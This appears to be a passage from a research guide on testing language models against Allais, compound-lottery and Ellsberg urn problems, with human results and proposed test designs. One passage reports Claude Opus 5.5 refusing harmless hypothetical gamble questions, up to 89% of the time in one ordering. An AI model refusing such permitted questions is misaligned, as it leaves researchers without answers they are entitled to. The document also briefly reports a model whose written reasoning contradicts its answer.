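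Another option is to state a goal under which the expected-value rule gives the wrong answer. For example, the prompt could specify that the user has to pay a $2,000 bill tomorrow and cares only about being able to pay it. B then gives the better chance in all four of Kahneman and Tversky's questions: 34% against 33%, 100% against 99%, 25% against 20% and 100% against 80%. A model that follows the goal always answers B, while one that calculates expected values by default always answers A. A model that switches has not applied the goal consistently. This too tests competence, because the goal determines the correct answers. A vaguer instruction, such as "the user dislikes risk", leaves the model to decide how much risk is acceptable, so its answers can be checked only for consistency.

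The tester can also use settings in which models already depart from expected value. In Mikaelson and colleagues' token gambles, Kimi K3's certainty equivalent fell from 9.6 tokens when it chose for itself to 7.8 when it chose for a human. GLM-5.2's fell from 9.5 to 8.3, and Claude Opus 5's from 9.1 to 8.0. An Allais problem about a human user's money would therefore test these models where arithmetic does not fully decide their answers. GPT-5.6 Sol did not respond to the change of beneficiary, so the pension scenario is a better starting point for that model. The story must be identical in both halves of the problem, because a model that reads a legal duty or a risk of ruin into only one half has a reason to switch that is unrelated to independence.

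Some models may refuse to answer. Claude Opus 5.5 refused so often in the same study that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. It refused up to a third of the time even on some gambles with no story. On the scenario about autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did. If a model refuses one half of an Allais problem more often than the other, the remaining answers for the two halves may come from different kinds of prompt, and this may look like a switch in preference. The tester should vary the order of the options equally in both halves and report the refusal rate for each half.

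## Testing whether a model reduces compound lotteries

A switch between the two halves of an Allais problem shows that reduction or compound independence has failed, but not which. Adding one question to the common-ratio problem separates them. In all three questions, A is the riskier option:

- Certainty question: A is an 80% chance of $4,000, and B is $3,000 for sure.
- Long-odds question: A is a 20% chance of $4,000, and B is a 25% chance of $3,000.
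- Two-stage question: a first draw ends the game with nothing 75% of the time. Otherwise the player gets A, an 80% chance of $4,000, or B, $3,000 for sure. The player has to pick A or B before the first draw.

In the two-stage question, A and B share a 75% branch that pays nothing. In the other branch, the prize for each is the matching option from the certainty question. Compound independence therefore requires a model to give the same answer to both questions.

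Multiplying the probabilities across the two stages gives the options in the long-odds question, so a model that reduces compound lotteries must give the same answer to the two-stage and long-odds questions. The prompt must ask the model to choose before the first draw, because a model that has already survived that draw faces the certainty question.

Consider again the chooser that discounts uncertain chances by 10%, and so takes B in the certainty question and A in the long-odds question. Its answer to the two-stage question depends on the order in which it calculates:

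- Working forward, it multiplies the stages first and then discounts the resulting 20% and 25%. A is worth $720 and B $675, so it takes A and violates compound independence.
- Working backward, it first values the 80% gamble at $2,880. It then discounts the 25% chance of getting that far to 22.5%. A is worth $648 and B $675, so it takes B and violates reduction.

### What people and GPT-3 answered

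In Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 study, 78% of 141 people chose B in the two-stage question. Most people also chose B in the certainty question but not in the long-odds question, so they seem to ignore the first draw, which is the same for both options, and answer as if they faced the certainty question. Kahneman and Tversky called this the isolation effect. It is a failure of reduction, and it fits Segal's view that people tend to satisfy compound independence. However, *Using eye tracking to examine strategies for evaluating compound lotteries* tested whether people work forward or backward, and found that both eye movements and choices supported reduction.

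There appears to be only one published test of this kind on a language model. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, put all three questions to Davinci, the largest version of GPT-3. They balanced the order of the options and recorded the probability that the model would choose A at temperature 1. This probability was 28% in the certainty question, 22% in the long-odds question and 67% in the two-stage question.

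| Chooser | Certainty | Two-stage | Long odds | What fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected-value maximiser | A | A | A | Neither |
| Expected-utility maximiser with u(x) = √x | B | B | B | Neither |
| Majority of people, 1979 | B | B | A | Reduction |
| 10% discount, working backward | B | B | A | Reduction |
| 10% discount, working forward | B | A | A | Compound independence |
| GPT-3 (Davinci), 2022 | B | A | B | Both |

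If we count the option GPT-3 chose more than half of the time as its preferred one, it violated both assumptions. These violations cancelled out, so its one-stage choices were consistent with independence, and a common-ratio test alone would not have detected them.

GPT-3 did not reduce compound lotteries, even though *Effective Generative AI* (2024) lists the isolation effect among the human biases it did not show. Binz and Schulz measured each bias as the difference in the log-odds of choosing A between two questions. For the long-odds and two-stage questions, the difference is zero for a chooser that reduces and positive for one that behaves like most people. The probabilities above give a difference of about −1.9, so GPT-3 departed from reduction by a wide margin, in the opposite direction from most people.

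I would not put much weight on this result.

The study used one wording per question, and only the two-stage prompt described a game with levels. Elsewhere in the study, GPT-3 was sensitive to small changes, such as the order of the cards in a logic puzzle, which changed its answer. Without several wordings of the two-stage question, we can't tell whether GPT-3 was responding to the extra draw or to the story around it.

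### Halevy's four urns

The three questions may not detect a general dislike of two-stage lotteries. Someone who values every two-stage lottery at 10% less than its one-stage equivalent still makes the same choice between A and B, because both are discounted by the same proportion. Detecting this dislike requires comparing two-stage lotteries with one-stage lotteries. Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, made this comparison using four urns, each holding ten balls that were red or black. The subject named a colour for each urn and won a prize if a ball drawn from it had that colour.

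- Known urn: five red balls and five black.
- Unknown urn: any mix, from no red balls to ten.
- Uniform urn: a ticket drawn from 11, numbered 0 to 10, sets the number of red balls.
- One-colour urn: a ticket drawn from two makes the balls all red or all black.

The chance of winning is one half for the known, uniform and one-colour urns, so someone who reduces compound lotteries values all three equally. Only the second draw is random for the known urn, and only the first is random for the one-colour urn, so comparing those two also tests time neutrality. A difference in value between the known and unknown urns shows the subject's attitude to ambiguity.

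The table gives the values different choosers would put on a bet with a $100 prize. The last two rows assume the chooser thinks of the unknown urn as if it were the uniform one.

| Chooser | Known | Uniform | One-colour | Unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected-value maximiser with even beliefs | $50 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Maxmin, with a chance of red between 0.4 and 0.6 | $50 | $50 | $50 | $40 |
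| 10% discount, working backward | $45 | $41 | $45 | $41 |
| Averse to spread in the first draw | $50 | $42 | $25 | $42 |

The chooser in the last row takes the square root of the chance of winning for each possible mix, averages the roots and squares the average. This lowers the value of urns whose chance of winning varies widely across the possible mixes. A subjective expected-utility maximiser may also value the unknown urn above the known one if it believes one colour is more common and bets on that colour.

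Halevy asked 104 people for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet when the prize was 2 Canadian dollars, and then asked another 38 people about the same bets with a prize of $20. In the second group, the average price was $8.37 for the known urn, $7.74 for the one-colour urn, $7.25 for the uniform urn and $6.66 for the unknown urn.

Halevy classed 25 of the 142 subjects as expected-utility maximisers and one as a maxmin chooser. Another 58 came closest to valuing the known and one-colour urns equally, and the remaining 58 came closest to the pattern in which value falls or rises steadily with the spread of the first draw. The even split between these last two groups is uncertain because 47 subjects ranked the urns in an order that none of the theories predicts, and Halevy assigned them to whichever pattern fit best.

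The link between reducing compound lotteries and being neutral to ambiguity was much clearer. Of the 23 subjects who gave the known, uniform and one-colour urns the same price, 22 also gave the unknown urn that price. If the two attitudes were unrelated, between four and five would be expected to do so. Of the 28 subjects who were neutral to ambiguity, 22 reduced compound lotteries.

Seventeen of Halevy's subjects priced all four bets at exactly half the prize. They may have calculated expected values or just picked a convenient number. Halevy still found a link between reduction and neutrality to ambiguity after removing them, but they are the subjects a language model is most likely to resemble. A model that calculates "$50" for all four bets looks like one of Halevy's reducers, and its answers are no evidence that reduction causes neutrality to ambiguity.

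### Whether reduction explains attitudes to ambiguity

Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido (2015), in *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*, found a much weaker link between reducing compound lotteries and being neutral to ambiguity. They asked French students to choose between bets on €50 and a rising series of sure amounts. In the study that included an unknown urn, 75 of the 115 subjects were from an elite engineering school and 40 were from other fields. Most of the subjects who were neutral to ambiguity did not reduce compound lotteries. Almost a quarter of all the subjects who did reduce them were not neutral to ambiguity, and all of these were from the engineering school.

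The engineers are probably a better guide to language models than Halevy's sample, because current models can also multiply probabilities easily. The engineers could reduce a lottery with given probabilities, but they did not necessarily treat an unknown urn as a fair bet.

Abdellaoui and colleagues also varied the chance of winning in bets offered to 94 other subjects. In one type of compound bet, the experimenter filled the second urn by drawing balls at random from the first. Subjects valued this bet less than a simple bet with the same overall chance of winning. The average difference was €0.66 when that chance was 1/12, €1.93 when it was 1/2 and €3.02 when it was 11/12. A test that uses only small chances of winning may therefore miss most of the effect.

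These studies measure correlations. Wu, Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *On the Psychological Foundations of Ambiguity and Compound Risk Aversion*, ran an experiment to find out what causes them. They taught one group to reduce compound lotteries and taught a control group the basics of a foreign language. They compared three explanations:

- People understand compound lotteries but dislike them, and see unknown urns as compound lotteries. Training should then change neither attitude.
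- People avoid compound lotteries because they cannot reduce them, and see unknown urns as compound lotteries. Training should then weaken both aversions.
- People dislike unknown probabilities, and compound lotteries seem to have unknown probabilities to anyone who cannot do the multiplication. Training should then weaken only the aversion to compound lotteries.

The results matched the last explanation. Training removed almost all of the aversion to compound lotteries but had no significant effect on ambiguity aversion, whether the bets concerned urns or the prices of foreign securities. In the control group, aversion to unknown urns correlated at 0.64 with aversion to symmetric compound lotteries and at 0.71 with aversion to asymmetric ones. Both correlations are about as high as the correlation between two measurements of the same attitude. In the trained group, the correlation was low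 and not significant.

If language models are similar, a model that multiplies well will reduce compound lotteries but may still avoid urns with unknown contents. Qwen3-4B seems to fit this description, since it followed expected value in simple gambles but avoided unknown odds. Halevy's result would suggest that this combination is rare.

### Telling inability from unwillingness

A model may fail a reduction test because it cannot multiply the probabilities, because it can but doesn't do so when choosing, or because it prefers one draw to two. A calculation check helps distinguish these causes. In a new session, the tester describes option A of the two-stage question and asks for the overall chance of winning $4,000. The correct answer is 20%. The check needs its own session because a model that has just multiplied the probabilities is more likely to use the result in its choice.

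If the model gives the right probability but its choices violate reduction, the tester can repeat the choice with the overall chances printed in the prompt, which is roughly equivalent to Wu and colleagues' training. If the violation disappears, the model was probably not doing the calculation when it chose. If it persists, the model treats the two-stage lottery differently even when given the reduced probabilities. The model may also infer from the printed numbers which answer the tester wants, so a control prompt should include an equally long statement that is true but irrelevant.

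Reading the model's written reasoning cannot replace the check, because the reasoning may not match the answer. In an example from Tak and colleagues, Qwen3-8B had to choose between $20 and $30. It wrote in its reasoning that it should answer "Indifferent" because a model cannot receive money, but then answered "$30".

A riskless version of the same problem can also reveal arithmetic errors. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) adapted an experiment in which a lottery pays the contents of one randomly chosen box, while its "mirror" opens every box and pays the average. The mirror involves no risk, so its correct value is the expected value of the lottery. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku misvalued both versions in the same way, overvaluing small chances and undervaluing large ones. More capable models, including GPT-4o, valued both close to the expected value. The weaker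 models' errors therefore probably came from miscalculation rather than an attitude to risk.

A mirror of the two-stage question could have four rooms with five boxes in each. Four boxes in one room hold $4,000 each, and the other boxes are empty. The payment is the average over all the boxes, which is $800. A model that gives another figure has misread the structure or made an arithmetic error, so its choices in the risky version are weak evidence of its preferences.

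### Nearby evidence on other models

No published study appears to have put the three questions to a later model, and the existing test batteries are not a substitute. Tak and colleagues' battery has no question about reduction. Raman and colleagues included an item called independence over lotteries, but it tests whether the presence of a third lottery changes the ranking of the first two. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* concentrates on transitivity.

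*A Pilot Evaluation of ChatGPT and DALL-E 2 on Decision Making* (2023) comes closer to testing reduction, but its question was too easy. In the prompt, the user preferred a watch to an egg and could choose between two bets, one with a 50% chance each of a watch or a computer and the other with a 50% chance each of an egg or a computer. ChatGPT recommended the bet with the watch. Each bet has only one draw, so there is nothing to reduce, and anyone who respects dominance would give the same answer.

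Some evidence suggests that a model can be good at calculation without making choices that fit expected utility. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested models from four companies on classic questions about beliefs, which have correct answers, and about preferences. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten belief questions correctly, while the older Gemini 1.0 Pro answered only two correctly. On the preference questions, newer and larger models moved away from expected utility. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of the six questions, and Claude 2 gave it to one. Instructing the models to act as rational investors who use expected utility helped only modestly.

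Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and Mikaelson and colleagues' 2026 results suggest that the trend has since reversed, at least for simple gambles. A current reasoning model will probably pass a two-stage test with dollar prizes. But a model can easily pass that test by calculating expected value, because working forward (0.2 × $4,000) and working backward (0.25 × $3,200) both give $800. It is much less clear what a model will do when the prizes have no dollar value or when the story gives it a reason to prefer certainty.

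### A design that is ready to run

The design below measures both the size and the direction of any violation. Each question goes in a new session, with the model version, reasoning setting and temperature held fixed. The options appear in reverse order in half of the sessions.

1. Calculation check. Ask for the overall chance of winning in options A and B of the two-stage question, and in the uniform and one-colour urns. The correct answers are 20%, 25%, 50% and 50%. Run each question 20 times.
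2. Switching amounts. Replace the $3,000 in all three linked questions with amounts from $2,450 to $3,650, in steps of $100. These amounts avoid $3,200, where an expected-value maximiser is indifferent. Twenty sessions for each amount make 780 in total. For each question, estimate the amount at which the model chooses B half of the time, and extend the range if it never switches.
3. Urns. Offer a $100 bet on each of the four urns against sure amounts from $21 to $61, in steps of $4. Let the model name its colour. Twenty sessions for each amount make 880 in total. Choices are safer than stated prices here, because a chooser may price one bet higher and still pick the other.
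4. Direct comparison. Offer a $100 bet on the known urn against a $102 bet on the one-colour urn, then swap the prizes. A model that reduces takes the $102 bet both times. Do the same with the uniform urn.
5. Printed chances. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the overall chances in the prompt, and again with the irrelevant statement.
6. Rewording. Repeat the two-stage question in at least five wordings, some of which do not mention a game or levels.

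The direct comparison uses unequal prizes because, with equal prizes, a model that reduces compound lotteries is indifferent, and its answer may depend on the label or position of each option. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* points out that an indifferent model with no such bias gives each label half of the probability. A few sessions with equal prizes, with the labels and positions varied separately, will therefore help show how large the bias is.

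Compound independence predicts that the switching amounts for the two-stage and certainty questions are equal, and reduction predicts the same for the two-stage and long-odds questions. The tester should report each difference with a 95% interval. A reasonable rule is to call two amounts equal only if the whole interval lies within $100 of zero. If the interval includes zero but is too wide to meet this rule, the tester should run more sessions before deciding whether the model passed.

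| Hypothesis | Calculation check | Switching amounts | Known, uniform and one-colour urns | Effect of printing the chances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calculates expected value | Correct | All $3,200 | All $50 | None |
| Risk-averse expected utility | Correct | Equal, below $3,200 | Equal, below $50 | None |
| Favours certainty, reduces | Correct | Two-stage equals long-odds; certainty is lower | Equal | None |
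| Favours certainty, works backward out of habit | Correct | Two-stage equals certainty; long-odds is higher | Uniform is lowest | Two-stage moves to the long-odds amount |
| Dislikes two-stage lotteries as such | Correct | May show no violation | Known is highest | Little or none |
| Cannot multiply the stages | Wrong | Two-stage differs from long-odds | Unequal | Violations shrink |
| Reacts to the story | Correct | Two-stage changes with the wording | May change with the wording | Depends on the wording |

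To keep the model from answering by calculating expected values, the tester can run step 2 with the holiday version of the common-ratio problem. The added two-stage question gives a 25% chance of reaching the choice between Bangkok for sure and a chance p of Cardiff, and a 75% chance of Amsterdam. The tester varies p instead of the sure amount, and sets the chance of Cardiff in the long-odds question to p/4. An expected-utility maximiser switches at the same p in all three questions.

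Halevy's link between failing to reduce compound lotteries and ambiguity aversion is a correlation across people, and one model supplies only one data point, however many sessions the tester runs. The tester can instead look for the link within a single model by stating the overall chances for the uniform and one-colour urns. If this removes the model's aversion to those urns but doesn't change how it values the unknown urn, the model behaves like Wu and colleagues' trained subjects, and its failure to reduce does not explain its aversion to ambiguity.

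## Testing probabilistic sophistication with Ellsberg urns

Unlike a reduction test, which gives every probability in the prompt, a test of probabilistic sophistication leaves some out and checks whether the model's choices fit any single set of beliefs about them. The standard questions come from Daniel Ellsberg, who published two urn problems in 1961 as a challenge to Savage's theory of subjective expected utility.

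### The two-urn and three-colour problems

In the two-urn problem, the known urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black balls. The unknown urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportions. The chooser answers two questions:

- Red question: $100 if a ball from the known urn is red, or $100 if a ball from the unknown urn is red.
- Black question: $100 if a ball from the known urn is black, or $100 if a ball from the unknown urn is black.

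Many people choose the known urn both times. Suppose someone strictly prefers it both times, and let q be the probability they give to red in the unknown urn. All the prizes are equal, so anyone who respects dominance prefers the bet with the higher chance of winning. Choosing the known urn for red then implies that q is below 1/2, and choosing it for black implies that 1 − q is below 1/2, so q would have to be both below and above 1/2, which is impossible. The argument does not use utilities, so it rules out probabilistic sophistication as well as subjective expected utility.

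The three-colour problem uses the single urn described earlier, in which a third of the balls are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. In the version below, the urn holds 90 balls, 30 of them red, and the chooser again makes two choices:

- First pair: $100 on red, or $100 on yellow.
- Second pair: $100 on "red or black", or $100 on "yellow or black".

Red wins with probability 1/3 and "yellow or black" with probability 2/3. The probability of yellow could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and that of "red or black" anywhere from 1/3 to 1. Adding black to the bets on red and yellow raises both probabilities by the same amount, so a chooser with a single probability measure picks either red and "red or black", or yellow and "yellow or black".

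People tend to pick the two bets with known chances instead. Nobandegani and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Weber and Tan in which 59.8% of subjects chose red and 71.5% chose "yellow or black". If the same people answered both questions, at least 31% of them made both choices. *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) cites a survey of 39 such experiments in which, on average, slightly more than half of the subjects were ambiguity averse.

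The pattern is not always a mistake. Pawitan and Lee describe how experts reacted when Ellsberg also gave them the problems. Some kept to the sure-thing principle, and some violated it but felt guilty. Others, including Savage, believed in the principle and were dismayed to find they wanted to violate it. A tester who sees the same pattern in a language model therefore has to find out whether it reflects a stable attitude to unknown odds or an error.

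### Urn choices by language models

Nobandegani and colleagues gave the three-colour problem to the 2023 version of GPT-4 that passed their Allais questions. It chose red in the first pair and "yellow or black" in the second, as most people do.

GPT-4 explained its first choice by noting that the chance of yellow could be as low as zero. For its second choice, it wrote that "yellow or black" gave a higher chance of winning because the number of winning balls is always 60. But "red or black" has between 30 and 90 winning balls, and it has the better chance whenever the urn holds fewer than 30 yellow balls. The second explanation confuses a known chance with a higher one. Because of this error, Nobandegani and colleagues warn against simply reading the switch as ambiguity aversion.

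They then added a rule to the prompt, which they call the invariance principle, that a chooser can remove any event two options have in common. This is the sure-thing principle written as an instruction. GPT-4 crossed out black in the second pair, which left red against yellow, and chose "red or black". It still chose red in the first pair, so it no longer switched between the pairs.

This is weak evidence that the rule made GPT-4's preferences more coherent. GPT-4 still favoured red because there might be few yellow balls, and it gave the same answer to both questions because the rule turned the second into a copy of the first. The rule is equally valid in reverse, when black is added to both options of the first pair. If GPT-4 then chose yellow, its answer would depend on the direction in which it applied the rule. Nobandegani and colleagues did not report testing this, and they saw GPT-4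 give faulty reasons in some runs even with the rule in the prompt.

Bini and colleagues used the two-urn problem, with a $20 prize on every bet. They put the red and black questions in the same prompt, so each run produced both answers. They ran the prompt 100 times on each of their four main models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B), all released by 2024. All four chose the known urn for both colours in every run. This was the only one of the study's six preference questions on which all four models gave the typical human answer every time.

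This fits the study's wider contrast between preference questions and belief questions. The newer models were 23 percentage points less likely than their predecessors to answer a preference question as expected utility requires, but 41 points more likely to answer a belief question correctly. The researchers conjecture that training on human feedback made the models' preferences more human, while more data and computing power improved their statistical reasoning.

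Bini and colleagues class the urn problem as a preference question, but the model has to form a belief about the unknown urn before it can compare the bets. The model can work out the correct answer to a belief question from the prompt, but not the chance of red in the unknown urn. A high score on the belief questions therefore provides little evidence about how a model will treat the urn.

Tak and colleagues' urn task from January 2026 appears to be the most recent direct test. They tested small open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families, several of which were also tested with the axiom battery. In a typical prompt, the known urn held 25 red balls and 25 black, the unknown urn held 50 balls in an unspecified ratio, and drawing a red ball from the chosen urn paid $30. The researchers varied the prize and randomized the order of the options. Most models chose the known urn nearly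 every time, which Tak and colleagues describe as far stronger ambiguity aversion than people usually show.

The instruction-tuned version of Olmo3-7B mostly followed the order in which the options appeared, which made it seem neutral at first. When the order is random, a model that always picks the first option chooses each urn half the time. A rate near 50% is therefore evidence of neutrality only if the tester also checks for position effects.

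No newer study tests frontier models for ambiguity aversion. *From Insurance to Urns* (Helzner, 2026) introduces a series that uses Ellsberg-style gambles, but it measures how closely choices follow subjective expected utility rather than ambiguity aversion.

### Two innocent explanations

A model can choose the known urn in these tests and still be probabilistically sophisticated. It may assign the winning colour a lower probability in the unknown urn than in the known one. Or it may assign the two colours in the unknown urn equal probabilities, in which case the bets are equally good and it can pick either one.

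Tak and colleagues' task allows both explanations because only red wins. A model that gives red a probability of 40% in the unknown urn should choose the known urn every time. The tester would have to offer the same bet on black to find out whether the model gives black a higher probability than red.

Bini and colleagues asked about both colours, so a fixed belief that one colour is rare can't explain their result. Nor can a fixed belief explain GPT-4's switch in the three-colour problem, because yellow would have to be both less and more probable than red. Both results could still come from tie-breaking. If q is exactly 1/2, or if yellow and black each have probability 1/3, the options in each choice are equally good and any pattern of answers is consistent with probabilistic sophistication. A model would probably assume these equal probabilities if the prompt gave no reason to favour one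 colour.

Models seem to break ties in a consistent direction. Most models in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* took the sure amount when expected values were equal, and a model could break ties towards the known urn in the same way. Choosing the known urn 100% of the time is no evidence against this, because an indifferent model with a fixed tie-break would do the same. The comparison with people in Tak and colleagues' study therefore treats how often an option is chosen as if it measured the strength of an attitude.

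The same problem affects Tak and colleagues' attempt to change the models' behaviour with emotions. When they altered the internal activations of Qwen3-4B to induce sadness, it chose the known urn less often. When they told it to act sad, it chose the known urn slightly more often. These changes could reflect a different attitude to unknown odds or a different way of breaking ties.

The tester has to infer the model's probability of red from its choices rather than ask for it, because the choices may not follow from the number the model gives. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) showed models irrelevant images and then had them choose between a safe and a risky asset. Positive images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points but had little effect on the models' stated probability that the risky asset was good. A model might likewise put the chance of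 red at 50% but choose as if it were lower.

### Paying a dollar more on the unknown bets

A small bonus rules out the tie-break. The tester offers a choice between a $100 bet on the known urn and a $101 bet on the unknown urn, once with red as the winning colour and once with black. Suppose the model is probabilistically sophisticated and assigns red probability q in the unknown urn.

- If q is 1/2 or more, the unknown urn dominates the known urn in the red question. Its chance of paying at least $100 is at least as high, and only the unknown urn can pay $101.
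- If q is 1/2 or less, the probability of black is 1/2 or more, so the unknown urn dominates in the black question.

At least one of these conditions must hold, so a sophisticated model takes the unknown urn at least once. If a model takes the known urn both times, no value of q can explain its choices. The proof holds for any attitude to risk, because it assumes only that the model prefers more money and a better chance of getting it.

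In the three-colour problem, the tester pays $101 for a winning bet on yellow or on "red or black", and $100 for one on red or on "yellow or black". Let y be the probability the model assigns to yellow. Red wins with probability 1/3, so a sophisticated model that chooses red over yellow must assign y a value below 1/3. Otherwise yellow would offer at least as good a chance of a larger prize. If the model also chooses "yellow or black", which wins with probability 2/3, over "red or black", which wins with probability 1 − y, then 1 − y must be below 2/3, so y must be above 1/3. These requirements contradict each other, so GPT-4's switch would refute sophistication if it persisted with the $1 bonus in place.

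The opposite switch, from yellow to "red or black", does not refute probabilistic sophistication here, because a model that assigns y a value of exactly 1/3 makes both of these choices to collect the extra dollar. A test of whether a model prefers unknown odds should put the bonus on the known bets instead.

The bonus also prevents the test from isolating the sure-thing principle. In the second pair, a black ball now pays $101 under one bet and $100 under the other, so the chooser can't ignore that outcome when comparing them. Repeated choices of the known bets refute subjective expected utility and probabilistic sophistication, but they don't show which of Savage's postulates has failed.

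Both versions of the test rely on two answers, and a model may hold a different belief about the urn in each session. The tester can allow for this by adding the share of red sessions in which the model takes the known urn to the share of black sessions in which it does. A sophisticated model takes the known urn in the red question only when q is below 1/2, and in the black question only when q is above 1/2. If the distribution of beliefs across sessions is the same for both questions, the two shares cannot add up to more than 100%. If a model takes the known urn in 70% of the red sessions and 65% of the black sessions, the total is 135%, so no mixture of beliefs can explain the answers. A model that guesses, or that always picks the first of two options in random order, has a total of about 100%, so only a total clearly above 100% counts as a violation.

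In a design by Kuzmics and colleagues, a single answer can refute sophistication. The known urn holds 49 white balls and 51 red, and the unknown urn holds 100 balls that are green or yellow. The chooser picks one of three bets with the same prize: white from the known urn, or green or yellow from the unknown urn. Either green or yellow must have a probability of at least 50%, so a sophisticated chooser never bets on white, which has a 49% chance. Lowering the known chance by one percentage point has the same effect as adding a dollar to the unknown prize.

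Urns with more colours can provide less familiar questions. *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity* (Kratochvíl, Jiroušek and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,486 decisions people made in urn tasks. In some of these tasks, the urn held between 5 and 12 balls, exactly one of which was red, and the mix of other colours was unspecified. A tester could use this design to test sophistication without a bonus. Suppose an urn holds ten balls in up to six colours, exactly one ball is red, and the model can bet $100 on any colour. Red has a 10% chance. The other five colours share the remaining 90%, so at least one of them has a chance of 18% or more. A sophisticated model would never bet on red, but a maxmin chooser would, because any other colour might be missing from the urn.

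A model might also appear to lack probabilistic sophistication if it suspects a trick. If it thinks someone filled the urn to make it lose, it may believe that whichever color it bets on, red or black, is rare. People may have similar worries. Chen, in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, points out that in a typical experiment somebody else knows what is in the urn, and it is reasonable to avoid betting against someone who knows more. When Chen removed this difference in information but left the odds unknown, subjects preferred the ambiguous bet. A prompt for a language model should therefore specify that a machine filled and sealed the urn before anyone chose the bets, and that nobody knows its contents.

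One dollar may also be too small a difference to change the model's choice. The tester can raise the prize on the unknown urn in steps and record the prize at which the model switches to that urn for each colour. A risk-neutral maxmin chooser who thinks the chance of red is between 0.4 and 0.6 values the unknown bet at 0.4 times the prize. It switches at $125 for both colours, because 0.4 × $125 equals the known bet's value of $50. If it considers every mix possible, it never switches, because its worst case is no chance of winning.

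### The two-ball urn

If a model chooses the known urn in both bonus questions, it isn't probabilistically sophisticated, but its answers don't show why it chose that way. It may be using maxmin, assuming the worst possible mix for each bet. Or it may avoid any option with unknown odds, even when the uncertainty could only help it. A bet on two balls can distinguish the two.

Jabarian and Lazarus (2023), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, offered people a bet in which they draw a ball, put it back and draw again from the same urn. They win if both balls have the same colour. With the known urn, the chance of winning is 50%. If a fraction r of the balls in the unknown urn are red, the chance is:

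r² + (1 − r)² = 1/2 + 2(r − 1/2)²

The last term is never negative, so the chance of winning with the unknown urn is always at least 50%. With 60 red and 40 black balls, the chance is 0.36 + 0.16 = 52%. It rises to 68% with an 80/20 mix and 100% with only one colour.

The worst mix the unknown urn can have is 50/50, which is as good as the known urn, so a maxmin chooser is indifferent when the prizes are equal and takes the unknown urn if it pays a dollar more. Fear of a bad mix therefore can't explain why someone would turn down the larger prize. A single such refusal also shows that the chooser is not probabilistically sophisticated, provided it accepts that both draws come from the same urn with replacement.

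Many people value the known urn more anyway. Jabarian and Lazarus asked 708 people in the United States for their certainty equivalents when the prize was $3, and 44.6% valued the known urn more than the unknown urn. The average value was $1.10 for the known urn and $1.01 for the unknown urn.

Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main reason subjects avoided the unknown urn. A subset of 179 subjects also valued two-ball bets on urns where the number of red balls was limited to a range. Their average value was $0.99 for an urn with 40 to 60 red balls out of 100, $1.32 for 60 to 100, and $2.08 for 95 to 100. Of these subjects, 147 ranked the three bets correctly, and they were just as averse to the unknown urn as the other subjects. Jabarian and Lazarus could not rule out that some people imagined a fresh random mix for each draw. But if red and black are equally likely on average, this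 belief makes the unknown urn as good as the known one, so it does not explain a strict preference for the known urn.

Kuzmics and colleagues found a similar result with their white, green and yellow bets. They told subjects to expect two draws from the unknown urn before the bet. The subjects had to choose in advance which bet to make after each possible outcome of the draws. The most common plan, chosen by 13 of 27 people, was to bet on green after two greens, on yellow after two yellows, and on white after one of each.

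Betting on white after one green and one yellow wins 49% of the time. A better plan is to bet on the colour of the first ball. If the fraction of green balls is g, this bet wins with probability g when green came first and 1 − g when yellow came first. The two orders are equally likely, so the average chance of winning is 50% for any mix that contains both colours. Of the 27 subjects, 18 chose a plan that was worse than some other plan for every such mix. The sample is small, but none of those 18 plans is consistent with standard theories of ambiguity aversion, including maxmin.

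No published study seems to have tested a language model with the two-ball urn. In its written reasons for the three-colour problem, GPT-4 focused on the lowest possible number of winning balls, as a maxmin chooser would. If that reasoning drove its choices, GPT-4 should accept the unknown urn in the two-ball bet when that urn pays a dollar more.

A tester should limit the range of possible mixes. If the urn can hold anything from 0 to 100 red balls out of 100 and each mix is equally likely, the two-ball bet on the unknown urn wins 67% of the time. This advantage could hide a moderate dislike of unknown odds. If the urn holds between 45 and 55 red balls, the chance of winning is between 50% and 50.5%. The tester can then use the same urn for the red question, the black question and the two-ball question.

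The table shows how much four risk-neutral choosers value the unknown urn when it pays $101. The known urn pays $100 and is worth $50 in every question, so a chooser takes the unknown urn whenever they value it above $50.

| Chooser | Red question | Black question | Two-ball question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thinks every mix from 45 to 55 is equally likely | $50.50 | $50.50 | $50.70 |
| Thinks the urn holds 45 red balls | $45.45 | $55.55 | $51.01 |
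| Maxmin over all mixes from 45 to 55 | $45.45 | $45.45 | $50.50 |
| Thinks every mix is equally likely, but takes 10% off bets with unknown odds | $45.45 | $45.45 | $45.63 |

A model that takes the known urn in all three questions resembles the last chooser, but it may have failed to work out the odds. The tester can check for this with the calculation check and the printed chances from the reduction test. The tester can ask for the chance of drawing two matching balls from a 60/40 urn, then repeat the two-ball question, adding that the unknown urn wins at least half the time whatever its mix.

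The word "unknown" may make the model refuse the bet, since it appears in many descriptions of Ellsberg's problem. The tester can replace it with a description such as "a sealed urn with between 45 and 55 red balls", and give the known urn an equally long description. If the model then accepts the $101 bet, it was probably reacting to the label. If it still refuses, it seems to avoid bets without an exact probability, even when the missing information could only improve its chances.

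## Separating real violations from noise, wording and memorised examples

Random answers cannot push the total in the $1-bonus version of the Ellsberg test above 100%, but occasional errors can look like a real violation in Allais problems. A model that maximises expected utility but sometimes picks the worse option by chance will tend to switch in the same direction as most people do.

### How noise imitates a violation

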